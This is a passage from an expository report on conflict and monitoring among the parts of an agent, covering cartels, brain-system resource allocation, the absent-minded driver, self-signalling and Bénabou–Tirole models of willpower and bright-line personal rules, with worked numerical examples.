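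Secrecy can also make the gain from a defection uncertain. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner study a ring of firms that agreed in advance who would win each auction. When the members worried about defection, they kept the planned winning bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose. A firm that wanted to undercut the planned winner had to guess how low to bid and might lose anyway. A calibration to the ring's bids suggests that randomizing the secret winning bid may have raised profits by about 56 per cent.

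How much the parts should see depends on which of the three effects matters most. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples where all three are present, the best amount of information for the cartel rises as firms become more patient, because patient firms are less tempted to cheat. It falls as demand becomes more persistent, because last month's figures are a better guide to where cheating would be profitable today.

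## How much do the systems of a brain know about one another?

The systems of a brain can learn about each other only through the connections they have, whereas a cartel can decide how much its members learn about each other. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) points out that one system usually detects a stimulus before the others do and passes the information along only some pathways. Some brain areas have no connection to each other, or a connection in only one direction. Economists would call this private information, and a few have modelled the brain as a firm whose head office directs departments that know things it doesn't.

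### A planner that lacks the facts

Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, divide the brain into two systems. A farsighted system sets the rules for a short-sighted one, which values only the present but alone knows how much the person would enjoy consuming something today. If the farsighted system asked, the short-sighted one would always report great enjoyment, because it ignores the later consequences. The best rule ties consumption to work in every period, which the 2006 working-paper version states as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

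An example shows the benefit and the drawback of this. Suppose a restaurant dinner gives 4 units of pleasure on half of all days and 1 on the others, and always costs 2 in lost savings. The farsighted system wants the dinner only on the good days but can't tell which they are, so it requires an extra hour of work for each dinner. The hour is as unpleasant as losing 2 units and earns pay that will later be worth 1.5, a net loss of 0.5. The short-sighted system ignores both the savings and the pay. It compares only the pleasure with the effort, so it chooses dinner only on good days.

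With full information, the person would average 1 per day. The rule yields 0.75 because she works hours that aren't worth the pay. That is still better than dining out every day, which yields 0.5, or never dining out, which yields 0.

Brocas and Carrillo also consider a system that wants tempting things more than their value justifies. The best rule is then a cap on consumption, which blocks the largest excesses but lets the informed system use what it knows below that limit. Neither rule relies on threats of future consequences, which would have no effect on a system that cares only about the present.

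### Grab until satiated

In the model by Alonso and colleagues, a person does three things at once, such as lifting a box while listening to a question and recognizing a face. A central executive divides a fixed amount of processing resources among the systems responsible for these tasks and tries to maximize their total performance. The executive knows what the motor task needs, but only the system responsible for each cognitive task knows what that task needs. Each system cares only about its own task, and the executive can't pay or fine it.

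Because a system always wants more until its need is met, the executive can't keep granting larger shares for larger requests without limit. The best it can do is give each cognitive system what it asks for up to a cap, which falls as the other system asks for more. Each cap has a floor, so a system is guaranteed some minimum however much the other needs.

In one of the paper's examples, the total budget is 1, and the motor task could use all of it. Each cognitive task's need is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the harm from a shortfall grows with the square of the shortfall. If the three tasks are equally important, each cognitive system is guaranteed 0.2 if it needs that much. Suppose listening needs 0.1 and recognizing the face needs 0.9. Listening gets its full 0.1, the cap for the face system rises to about 0.27, and the motor system gets the remaining 0.63. A fully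 informed executive would give listening nothing and the face system 0.45. Missing information thus favours easy tasks, which the person performs perfectly, over hard ones.

Averaged over all possible needs, performance in this example is about 20 per cent worse than with full information. It would be about 60 per cent worse if the executive always served the motor system first, or always served one particular cognitive system first.

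The brain could implement this rule with very little communication. The executive sends resources to all three systems at steady rates, and each cognitive system uses what arrives until it has enough. When one stops, the executive redirects its flow to the other two. Alonso and colleagues conclude that the systems need "virtually nil" knowledge of one another's needs or even existence. This is partly because they consider only rules under which each system does best to signal its true need whatever the others do. They chose this restriction because they found it implausible that brain systems form beliefs about one another.

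Merging the two cognitive systems would not remove the problem. The merged system would know both needs and divide its share well, but it would ignore the motor task. Merging is better when the cognitive tasks matter little, because the executive then gives them few resources and mainly needs those divided well. Separate systems are better when the cognitive tasks matter a great deal, because the executive then has more need to learn how much it can spare for the motor task, and two systems reveal more about that.

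It is uncertain how well the model describes a real brain. Regions of the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are often more active when people do two tasks at once, which would fit a central executive. But Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that this activity doesn't establish what the regions do, and the executive's work may be spread over several areas.

In both models, the hidden information is a need or a value, which the first section distinguished from a hidden action. The farsighted system can see that the person had dinner but can't tell whether the dinner was worth having.

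### Conflict without secrets

Systems can also conflict when nothing important is hidden. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) pair a patient long-run self with a series of short-run selves, each of which acts in one period and cares only about that period. The long-run self cares about today's pleasures as much as today's short-run self does, but it also cares about the pleasures of later short-run selves.

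In each period the long-run self moves first. It can exercise self-control by changing what the short-run self wants, but this lowers the utility of both. The short-run self sees the change and then acts. Because the long-run self can predict the response, the game has the same solution as one person's decision problem in which resisting temptation reduces utility. In most of their applications, Fudenberg and Levine also rule out uncertainty about which option the short-run self will find most tempting.

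In this model, it helps to restrict what the short-run self can reach. If it has access to all of a person's wealth, she saves less than she would without temptation, because saving more would take too much self-control. This shortfall disappears if the money is in a bank and the short-run self that withdraws it is not the one that will spend it. Better monitoring would not help, because a short-run self that ignores the future has a discount factor δ of 0.

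Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, later dropped the assumption of complete short-sightedness because it made the predictions depend too heavily on the exact timing of decisions. A short-run self that looks somewhat ahead could in principle respond to a threat. But the past enters the revised model as something closer to fatigue than to a record of misconduct, namely how much self-control the person has recently used, which makes further self-control harder or easier.

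### Selfish parts in a brain with one purpose

All these models assume that the systems have different goals, which is possible even if natural selection shaped the brain to serve one organism. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, assume that the whole decision-making system has a single purpose, that selection acts only on the whole, and that physiological limits restrict how the system can work. They show mathematically that, under such limits, an optimal system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another.

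Imagine an animal whose brain is too small to calculate the best balance between food and safety. One circuit pushes it towards food more strongly the hungrier it is, and another pushes it away from predators more strongly the closer they are. The animal would starve or be killed if it had only one of these circuits, but following the stronger push may be a good approximation to the right decision.

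Alonso and colleagues make a similar argument about wiring. A cooperative system would have to report its needs to the executive, or work out when its resources would do more good elsewhere and give them up. Either would require more connections or computation than simply consuming resources until it has enough. They leave open whether evolution has nevertheless produced systems that take some account of one another's needs.

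Livnat and Pippenger show that conflict within a brain can be optimal, but not that real brains contain it. Their result also complicates the idea that the parts of an agent ought to cooperate. In the running game, hoarding harms both modules and the robot. But if the hunger and fear circuits cooperated by pushing less hard, the animal might be worse off, much as customers are worse off when firms form a cartel.

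### What people can report about their choices

More direct evidence suggests that the system that produces a person's explanations has limited access to the processes behind her choices. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres, are an extreme case, but access also seems limited in ordinary people.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible general theories about what causes such behaviour. An outsider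 who hears about the situation can draw on the same theories and tends to give the same explanation.

Critics questioned whether the experiments were fair tests. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the designs hid the relevant cause from participants. A person who experiences only one version of a situation can't compare it with the others, as the experimenter can. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that the shoppers may even have been right. A shopper who looks from left to right, and switches whenever the latest pair seems at least as good as the best so far, is comparing quality, and position affects her choice only through the order in which she looks.

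*Choice blindness* experiments avoid part of this problem, because the experimenters know what each participant chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Including suspicions they mentioned afterwards raised the figure to about 26 per cent at most. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had.

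The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped samples of jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. But in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues found that access can improve a great deal. They repeated the experiment with faces, and for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

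The stocking experiments suggest that the explaining system may not receive information about what tipped a choice. The face experiments suggest that it may not reliably check an explanation against the choice itself, though participants may just have forgotten which face they picked. The interviews suggest that some of the missing information is available but takes effort to retrieve. In a repeated game, this is closer to a check that requires effort than to a signal that never arrives.

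### From limited access to a monitoring problem

Brain systems may not face the same difficulty as two modules with private sensors. The experiments don't show that either system gains from defecting or responds later to the other's defections. In the experiment with faces, the experimenter caused the mismatch, and no system in the participant's brain benefited from it. The shoppers' choosing system likewise gained nothing by keeping the role of position from the explaining system. The two systems might share every aim and merely communicate badly, which would make this a team problem.

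The model by Alonso and colleagues comes closer, because each system would benefit from taking more than its share. When they extend it to repeated tasks, the executive learns after each round what the systems needed, for example from how well each task went, and uses this to predict their next needs. A system that needed a lot in one round therefore gets a higher cap in the next. If the executive were deterring overuse, it would presumably lower the cap of a system that had taken too much.

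Evidence on task switching fits the forecasting account. When a hard task suddenly becomes easy and an easy one hard, brain scans show leftover activity in the previously busy system, while the newly important system gets too few resources. People briefly respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Other explanations are possible, such as a fixed loss of performance with every switch, but nothing in this pattern suggests that one system is punishing another for its past conduct.

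A monitoring problem could still arise in such a brain. If the executive saw only how much each system consumed, and never learned how much it had needed, a farsighted system could use too much today to get a higher cap tomorrow. Alonso and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the executive does learn the needs, and they think brain systems are most likely short-sighted anyway. An experimenter could test for a monitoring problem by varying whether the executive receives any sign of one system's overuse. If the system used less only when the executive would receive a sign of overuse, and lost resources after it received one, the system's behaviour would resemble that of a module in the running game.

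## What can later selves learn about the conduct and motives of earlier ones?

Unlike some brain systems, which have no connection through which to learn about one another, a person's later selves can learn about earlier ones through memory. But people forget some of what they did and even more of how they felt while doing it. How much this forgetting matters depends on whether the selves want the same things.

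### A driver who forgets

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both he has to sleep in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

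With a working memory he would get 4. Without one, he has to follow the same rule at both exits. If the rule is to leave, he gets 0, and if it is to continue, he gets 1. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

**4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².**

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Forgetting therefore loses him two-thirds of what he could have had.

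All of this loss comes from missing information. The selves at the first and second exits both want to get home, so this is a team problem, and threats of punishment could not improve the result. A pencil mark on the dashboard could supply the missing bit of information and raise his expected payoff by 8/3, but Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption.

They were more interested in what the driver should think once he reaches an exit. Under the best plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the exit in front of him is the first with probability 3/5. If he now reconsiders and chooses one new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, his best choice is 1/3 instead of 2/3. He would abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

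The conflict disappears if he treats his self at the other exit as a separate player who will keep to the plan. Leaving now gets him home only if this is the second exit, so it is worth 4 × 2/5, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing and neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations when he plans and when he acts, but that no paradox results. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect. For a composite agent, treating the selves as separate players seems more natural, since each self controls only its own choice.

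### Acting to think well of oneself

The driver knows what he wants and forgets only where he is. People are often unsure what they are like, and may choose an act partly for what it will tell them about their own character. Psychologists and economists call this *self-signalling*. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes a model by Bodner and Prelec in which a person cares what her tastes are but doesn't fully know them. She has two subselves, comparable to the ego and the superego, which exist at the same time but have different information. One chooses an action, and the other draws conclusions from it.

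For example, suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be generous or ungenerous. A generous person enjoys giving to charity, while an ungenerous one dislikes it as much as losing 3. Being certain that she is generous would be worth 5 to her, and thinking it 50% likely would be worth 2.5. The subself that chooses feels how much it minds giving, but the subself that judges sees only whether she gave.

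If ungenerous people never gave, an ungenerous woman could convince herself she was generous by donating, and she would give up 3 to gain 5. If they always gave, her donation would be no evidence of generosity, and she would not give up 3 to protect an opinion worth 2.5. In equilibrium, she gives two-thirds of the time. A donation then raises her confidence that she is generous to 60 per cent, which is worth exactly the 3 she loses by giving.

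Bodner and Prelec's model assumes that people value a good opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole explain why they might: in their model, a person's later behaviour depends on that opinion.

### When a weak-willed self resists

Suppose a smoker tries to quit over a weekend. Each morning she can start smoking at breakfast, for an immediate benefit of 3, or try to abstain. If she tries, she has a craving in the afternoon. Giving in then still brings a later benefit of 5, since half a day without cigarettes is better than nothing. Holding out is as unpleasant as losing 4 but brings a later benefit of 14. Bénabou and Tirole make four assumptions about her in their model.

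1. **Present bias.** In the morning she gives everything that comes later half its proper weight. During a craving, this weight, β, is 0.5 if she is strong-willed and 0.4 if she is weak-willed. Holding out improves her later benefit by 9, which feels like 4.5 to a strong-willed smoker and like 3.6 to a weak-willed one. If nothing else is at stake, the strong-willed smoker accepts the loss of 4 and the weak-willed one gives in.
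2. **Unknown willpower.** She finds out her β only during a craving. In the morning, an attempt to abstain feels worth 5 if she is strong-willed and 2.5 if she is weak-willed, compared with 3 for smoking at breakfast. With no further day to think about, she tries only if she believes there is at least a 20 per cent chance that she is strong-willed.
3. **Forgotten motives.** By Sunday she can't remember her β directly, so she has to infer it from what she did on Saturday.
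4. **Imperfect recall of lapses.** If she gave in on Saturday, she remembers this on Sunday with probability λ. If she held out, she never wrongly remembers a lapse.

Suppose she begins with enough confidence to try, but on Saturday afternoon finds that she is weak-willed. She will certainly give in on Sunday, when there is no later day to protect. She still wants Sunday's self to try, because half a day of abstinence is worth 5 and smoking from breakfast only 3. But a strong-willed smoker never gives in, so if Sunday's self remembers a lapse, it will conclude that she is weak-willed and smoke at breakfast.

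A lapse on Saturday therefore brings a loss of 2 on Sunday with probability λ. If the discount factor δ between the days is 0.9, this loss feels like 0.4 × 0.9 × 2λ, or 0.72λ, during the craving. She holds out if 3.6 + 0.72λ is at least 4, which requires λ to be at least about 0.56. In general, a weak-willed self whose starting confidence is high enough resists when

**c ≤ β × [(B − b) + δλ(b − a)],**

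where c is the unpleasantness of the craving, B and b are the later benefits of holding out and of giving in, and a is the payoff from not trying at all.

The assumption that people forget their motives has some support. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, who found that people's moment-to-moment reports during painful medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgements of the whole experience. Motives are also easier to revise in one's own favour than deeds, which often leave physical traces.

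A lapse has consequences in this model even though nobody punishes it. Sunday's self smokes at breakfast because it now thinks an attempt would fail. As in the first section, Saturday's action matters for what it reveals about a hidden characteristic. This makes the threat harder to withdraw than the ones in the running game. Two modules might agree to forgive a late run, but the smoker can't agree with herself to believe again that she is strong-willed. Bénabou and Tirole give this as a reason for their approach, since if a person knew her own β and played an infinitely repeated game with her later selves, there would be infinitely many equilibria and the selves could renegotiate the punishments.

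### Confidence, records and outside control

Saturday's weak-willed self always resists if the smoker starts with a confidence of at least 20 per cent and λ is above 0.56. With less confidence, the problem is the same as for the ungenerous donor. If weak-willed smokers always resisted, a Saturday without a lapse would prove nothing, and Sunday's self would still be too doubtful to try. Weak-willed smokers must give in often enough that remembering no lapse raises Sunday's confidence to exactly 20 per cent. If the smoker starts at 10 per cent, the model gives these results:

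| Chance of remembering a lapse (λ) | Weak-willed self resists on Saturday | Attempt on Sunday if she remembers no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% |

Bénabou and Tirole prove that both patterns hold in general. A weak-willed person exercises more self-control when she is more confident in her willpower, even though her actual willpower is the same, and when she is more likely to remember her lapses.

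Bénabou and Tirole link the effect of memory to Ainslie's report that patients who systematically record their impulsive behaviour tend to show less of it. They also cite Soman's finding that consumers remembered recent spending much better if they had paid by cheque, which requires writing down the amount, than by credit card. Writing the amount down and losing the money immediately also made people less inclined to buy more. Both findings fit the model, though a record could also help by drawing attention to a habit. In their slides on the model, Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately noted any fact that contradicted his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

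In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a person who keeps a journal doesn't have to record her lapses. She makes an entry only when she has held out, and the next morning she treats a blank page as a sign of a lapse. Suppose she remembers a lapse with probability λ = 0.8, always reads the journal, and finds that an entry takes effort worth 0.2, whether it is true or false. A false entry would help only if she also forgot the lapse, which happens one time in five, so it isn't worth the effort. With the journal, a weak-willed smoker who starts at 10 per cent confidence resists 44 per cent of the time instead of 31, the same rate as if she never forgot a lapse.

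Outside control can have the opposite effect. If somebody hides the smoker's cigarettes on Saturday, she abstains but learns nothing about her willpower. At a starting confidence of 10 per cent, she will then smoke at breakfast on Sunday. If she had been free to choose on Saturday and remembered no lapse, she would have tried to abstain 69 per cent of the time (with λ at 0.8). Bénabou and Tirole find that such control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to those with plenty. People who expect to be controlled later also have less reason to resist now, because their opinion of their own willpower will matter less.

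Bénabou and Tirole see support for this in Ainslie's observation that children whose parents restrain them heavily grow up to use fewer internal controls. That is fairly weak evidence, since parents may be stricter with children who already have trouble controlling themselves.

### Cold water and linked choices

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose actions for what those actions would reveal about them. As Bénabou and Tirole describe the experiment, participants kept a hand in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. Those led to believe that tolerating this kind of pain was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hands in longer, and those led to believe it was a sign of an unhealthy one took them out sooner.

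Holding a hand in cold water for longer can't improve a person's heart, so the participants seem to have done it to get good news about their health. But they may also have wanted the experimenters to think them healthy. No later choice depended on what they concluded about themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that caring about their opinion of themselves helps people resist temptation.

Kirby and Guastello (2001) came closer to that question. They first used auctions to find, for each participant, a smaller and a larger sum of money whose order of preference reversed with delay. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in 6 days, but the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered participants the immediate choice again and truthfully told them that they would also face it in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and that they could choose differently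 each time.

Knowing about the later choices led 33 per cent of participants to switch to the larger, later sum, a statistically significant effect. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of how participants would choose every time, 46 per cent switched, but the increase was not significant. In a third version, participants had to make one choice for the whole series, and 84 per cent took the larger sums. This result is further evidence of present bias, but it isn't evidence about precedents, because participants had no later choices to influence.

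The experiment suggests that some people treat a present choice as a guide to their future ones, and that this makes them more patient. It doesn't show that they were protecting an opinion of their own willpower, because thinking about five choices at once may have made the larger sums look more attractive. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether personal rules work because of self-reputation. A direct test would vary λ, for example by giving only some participants a record of their earlier choices and telling everyone beforehand who would get one.

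### Selves that share a goal but not trust

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), an essay about cooperation between a person's successive selves, models a "day" self that makes commitments and a "night" self that can keep them. The night self has a reason to keep them because doing so builds a reputation that will be useful on later days.

The essay notes that this depends on the same two selves returning every day. A night self that returns tomorrow can lose the day self's trust, much as a module in the running game can lose the other's cooperation. A night self that acted only once, like Monday's self in the first section, would have to care about its successors.

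The essay itself argues that distrust can do damage even if every self cares about the same stream of rewards. One of its examples is Dean, who would get more done if he went to bed early. He stays up late because he doesn't trust his later selves to work hard even if he rests for their benefit.

A small example shows how such a pattern can persist. Suppose that each day's self can follow an ambitious plan worth 2, follow a modest routine worth 1, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Every self expects all later selves to do nothing if any self departs from the routine. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, keeping to the routine forever is worth 10, while one day of the ambitious plan followed by nothing is worth only 2. Each self therefore keeps to the routine, although all of them would prefer that every self follow the ambitious plan.

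But the later selves might not carry out the threat to do nothing after a departure. If the next self expects its successors to do nothing in any case, it may as well take the 2 for itself. The essay raises the same objection to its formal example, and Piccione and Rubinstein report a general result that supports it. If a person remembers everything, a plan is the best available whenever no self could improve on it by changing only its own choice at any point, even one the plan never reaches. Selves with perfect memory and a shared goal can therefore be stuck with a worse plan only if they expect one another to carry out threats that would be against their own interests. The essay replies that people do sometimes carry out such threats, for example out of vengefulness, and that a self-image of deep distrust could make them credible.

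Forgetting can leave the selves with a worse outcome even without any threats. Suppose a person makes two choices in a row and forgets the first before making the second. Her payoffs are those of the coordination game described earlier (3 for choosing G twice, 1 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise). If each self expects the other to choose B, neither can gain by choosing G alone. Piccione and Rubinstein use an example of this kind to show that treating selves as separate players doesn't rule out inferior plans when recall is imperfect.

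The essay conjectures that people usually avoid such traps through an *identity*, which is roughly a model of oneself. A recovering alcoholic thinks of herself as sober, and she declines a drink because it would violate that identity, not because she has calculated how it would change her predictions about her later selves. She expects those later selves to respect it too. This would replace a long chain of reasoning about what each self believes about the others' beliefs, so it would probably take much less computation.

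In the standard theory, a present self can achieve self-control only by changing the options or incentives of later selves. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013) extends this theory with team reasoning, which allows a team to be an agent in its own right. A person who lasts over time can then count as an agent, as well as each of her momentary selves.

The conjecture about identity is unproven, and the essay's simplest version of it is a fixed routine. An identity can also preserve a bad pattern. Charlie, another of the essay's characters, thinks of herself as hard-working and would feel guilty about going to bed early after an unproductive day, so she stays up and ruins the next day too. It is also unclear how far an identity could replace monitoring. An identity may spare a self from having to predict the others, but an alcoholic who remembers drinking last night has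 good reason to doubt that she is still sober. Unless something other than past conduct maintains her identity, her trust in it still depends on her memory.

### Would perfect memory help?

The driver would gain from any improvement in his memory, because his selves agree about everything. The smoker's selves disagree, so whether a better memory would help her depends on what she remembers.

Bénabou and Tirole show that a person is always better off remembering every lapse than remembering none, but say it is not obvious whether every improvement in memory between those extremes helps if she starts with little confidence. The table above shows why. As λ rises from 0.6 to 1, a weak-willed smoker resists more often on Saturday, but after a clean record, Sunday's self makes an attempt only 56 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent.

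Remembering motives is more harmful. If the smoker could recall on Sunday exactly how weak her will had felt on Saturday, she would learn nothing new from her conduct. Holding out would no longer protect her reputation, so a weak-willed smoker would give in. Suppose she starts out confident and remembers every lapse. If she forgets her motives, she gets 10 on Saturday by holding out and 5 on Sunday by trying. If she remembers them, she gets 5 on Saturday, and 3 on Sunday because she doesn't try. Even partial memory can do this damage, since in the example she no longer reliably resists once the chance that she will remember her motives exceeds about 44 per cent.

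A strong-willed smoker who began with little confidence could benefit from the same memory. Remembering how she had felt would convince her that she could hold out, and she would always try again on Sunday. But a smoker can't know before her first craving whether she is strong-willed or weak-willed. If the model is right, a weak-willed smoker who held out on Saturday would do better to write down only that she didn't smoke, not how close she came.

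## Why do bright-line rules hold where flexible rules give way?

A smoker who has given up completely can easily tell whether she has kept her rule. If her rule is to smoke only when she really needs to, she has to decide whether each cigarette was necessary, and she will probably decide in her own favour. Total abstinence is a *bright-line rule*, a personal rule whose violation is hard to mistake or excuse. It also forbids some things that do little harm, such as one cigarette at a wedding. People often prefer such rules to flexible ones that look more sensible, partly because excuses make it hard for later selves to tell what an earlier self did.

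### Today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie's account of the will as a bargaining situation starts with how people discount delayed rewards. With a constant discount factor, a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, argue that a *hyperbolic* formula fits the choices of people and animals substantially better:

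**value = value without delay / (1 + k × delay),**

where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply at first and much more slowly later.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can choose a reward of 11 or a reward of 20 one day later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the two are worth 1 and about 1.67 to her, so she plans to wait. On the day it is due, the 20 is worth only 10 to her, so she takes the 11.

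Now suppose she faces this choice once a week for five weeks. If she chooses for all five weeks at once, the larger rewards are together worth about 15.0 and the smaller ones about 14.0, so she chooses to wait. With a constant discount factor, bundling the choices would not change her preference. The students in Kirby and Guastello's experiments became more patient when one choice covered a whole series. Ainslie and Monterosso found the same in rats that chose between sugar water immediately and a larger amount three seconds later. All eight rats tolerated more delay when one choice fixed their reward for three trials in a row.

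Outside an experiment, nobody forces a person to bundle her choices. She would most like to take the 11 this week and wait in the other four weeks, which is worth about 16.0 to her now. But she can't count on this plan if she regards this week's choice as the best evidence of what she will do next week. Each choice then becomes a test case, and if she gives in, she also stops expecting to be patient later.

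Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate this with a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only when her future smoking is in doubt, so today's cigarette must matter as a precedent.

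The evidence for this last step is weaker than that for hyperbolic discounting. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) reported no apparent disagreement about hyperbolic discounting among 26 commentators. But Ainslie and Monterosso concede that controlled experiments probably can't study a process in which people's predictions of their own behaviour feed back into that behaviour.

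The value of a precedent depends on which choices a person regards as similar. If this week includes her birthday, she may take the 11 and still expect to wait in the other weeks. But almost every week has something special about it. If she accepts a weak excuse now, she has to expect next week's self to find one too, and the plan worth 16.0 is no longer credible. A bright line leaves fewer differences between occasions to use as excuses.

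### Excuses that nobody can check

Bénabou and Tirole add excuses to their model of self-reputation, in which later selves infer a person's willpower from what she did. Two changes to the last section's smoker show how excuses work. A strong-willed smoker now gives later benefits a weight β of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a weak-willed one still gives them 0.4. One afternoon in five is also a bad one, when holding out is as unpleasant as losing 10 instead of 4. Holding out still adds only 9 to her later benefit, so on a bad afternoon she would be better off smoking.

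The smoker always remembers whether she gave in on Saturday. With these numbers, she tries to abstain on Sunday only if she thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that she is strong-willed. A strong-willed smoker always holds out on ordinary afternoons, and a weak-willed one always gives in on bad ones. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish four rules by whether a strong-willed smoker holds out on bad afternoons and whether a weak-willed one holds out on ordinary ones.

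| Rule | Strong-willed, bad afternoon | Weak-willed, ordinary afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Impulsive** | Gives in | Gives in |
| **Flexible** | Gives in | Holds out |
| **Bright line** | Holds out | Holds out |
| **Compulsive** | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible rule is the best of the four here, because she smokes only when holding out isn't worthwhile. It can work if Sunday's self knows what kind of afternoon Saturday's was. Strong-willed and weak-willed smokers both smoke on bad afternoons, so a cigarette then reveals nothing about her willpower. A cigarette on an ordinary afternoon would show that she was weak-willed, and fear of revealing this makes a weak-willed smoker hold out.

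Now suppose that Sunday's self can't tell a bad afternoon from an ordinary one. If both types followed the flexible rule, they would smoke equally often, so Sunday's self would learn nothing about her type from a cigarette. The rule would then collapse, because a weak-willed smoker would also smoke on an ordinary afternoon and blame a bad craving, since she would lose nothing on Sunday by doing so.

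The bright line holds because it allows no excuses. A strong-willed smoker never smokes under this rule, so any cigarette proves that the smoker is weak-willed. That is enough to make a weak-willed smoker hold out on ordinary afternoons, as in the last section. A strong-willed smoker has even more to lose, because trying again on Sunday is worth 9 to her on average, while smoking from breakfast is worth only 3. On a bad afternoon, holding out is worth 0.8 × (9 + 0.9 × 6) to her, or about 11.5, which exceeds the 10 she loses by doing so. Compared with the impulsive rule, the bright line makes a strong-willed smoker worse off by an average of 0.2 on Saturday and a weak-willed one better off by 4.

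A person's interpretation of a lapse can also be self-confirming. If she believes that only weak-willed people ever smoke, she won't dare to smoke if she is strong-willed, which makes the belief true. A cigarette is less damaging if she believes that strong-willed people smoke on bad afternoons. If she starts out 70 per cent confident that she is strong-willed and can't check her excuses, a cigarette lowers her confidence to about 32 per cent, which is still enough for her to try again on Sunday. But this forgiving interpretation gives a weak-willed smoker no reason to hold out. And if her starting confidence were below 62.5 per cent, a cigarette would leave her too doubtful to try again.

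Bénabou and Tirole find that confidence can make weak-willed people less likely to resist when their excuses can't be checked, because later selves more readily believe an excuse from someone they trust. This is the opposite of the effect described in the last section. A strong-willed person is more likely to hold out when she shouldn't, because she knows that later selves may distrust a genuine excuse they can't check.

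In the model, the strict interpretation produces a compulsive rule if a weak-willed smoker's β is 0.3 instead of 0.4, so that she gives in even on ordinary afternoons. A strong-willed smoker then suffers through bad afternoons to prove that she is strong-willed, but nobody gains any self-control. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. They suggest that someone with such a rule might be better off if she could forget her lapses.

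An experiment by Kivetz and Simonson has been cited as evidence that personal rules can be too strict. About 25 per cent of participants chose a luxury prize, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over a cash prize of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit towards grocery bills, only 8 per cent chose the credit. Those who chose the luxury explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something like rent. They seem to have wanted protection from their own thrift, though the experiment doesn't show that they were thrifty because they feared looking weak to themselves.

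A person who knows she is good at inventing excuses could adopt a rule never to look for any. Bénabou and Tirole argue that this rule can be self-enforcing, because if she later remembered searching for an excuse, that would suggest she didn't have a real one.

### What ambiguity costs

The formula for shared punishments in the running game can also measure the loss caused by an ambiguous rule. The following illustration is original to this report. Unlike the smoker, the person in it knows how strong her will is, so a lapse matters only because her later selves respond to it.

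Each day's self either resists a temptation or gives in. Giving in raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the payoff of the next day's self by 3. Each self gets 2 if all of them resist and 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 if all of them give in. Each self weights all later payoffs by β = 1/4, and the daily discount factor δ is close to 1. The next self's loss of 3 therefore counts as only about 0.75 to the current self, so giving in seems better by about 0.25.

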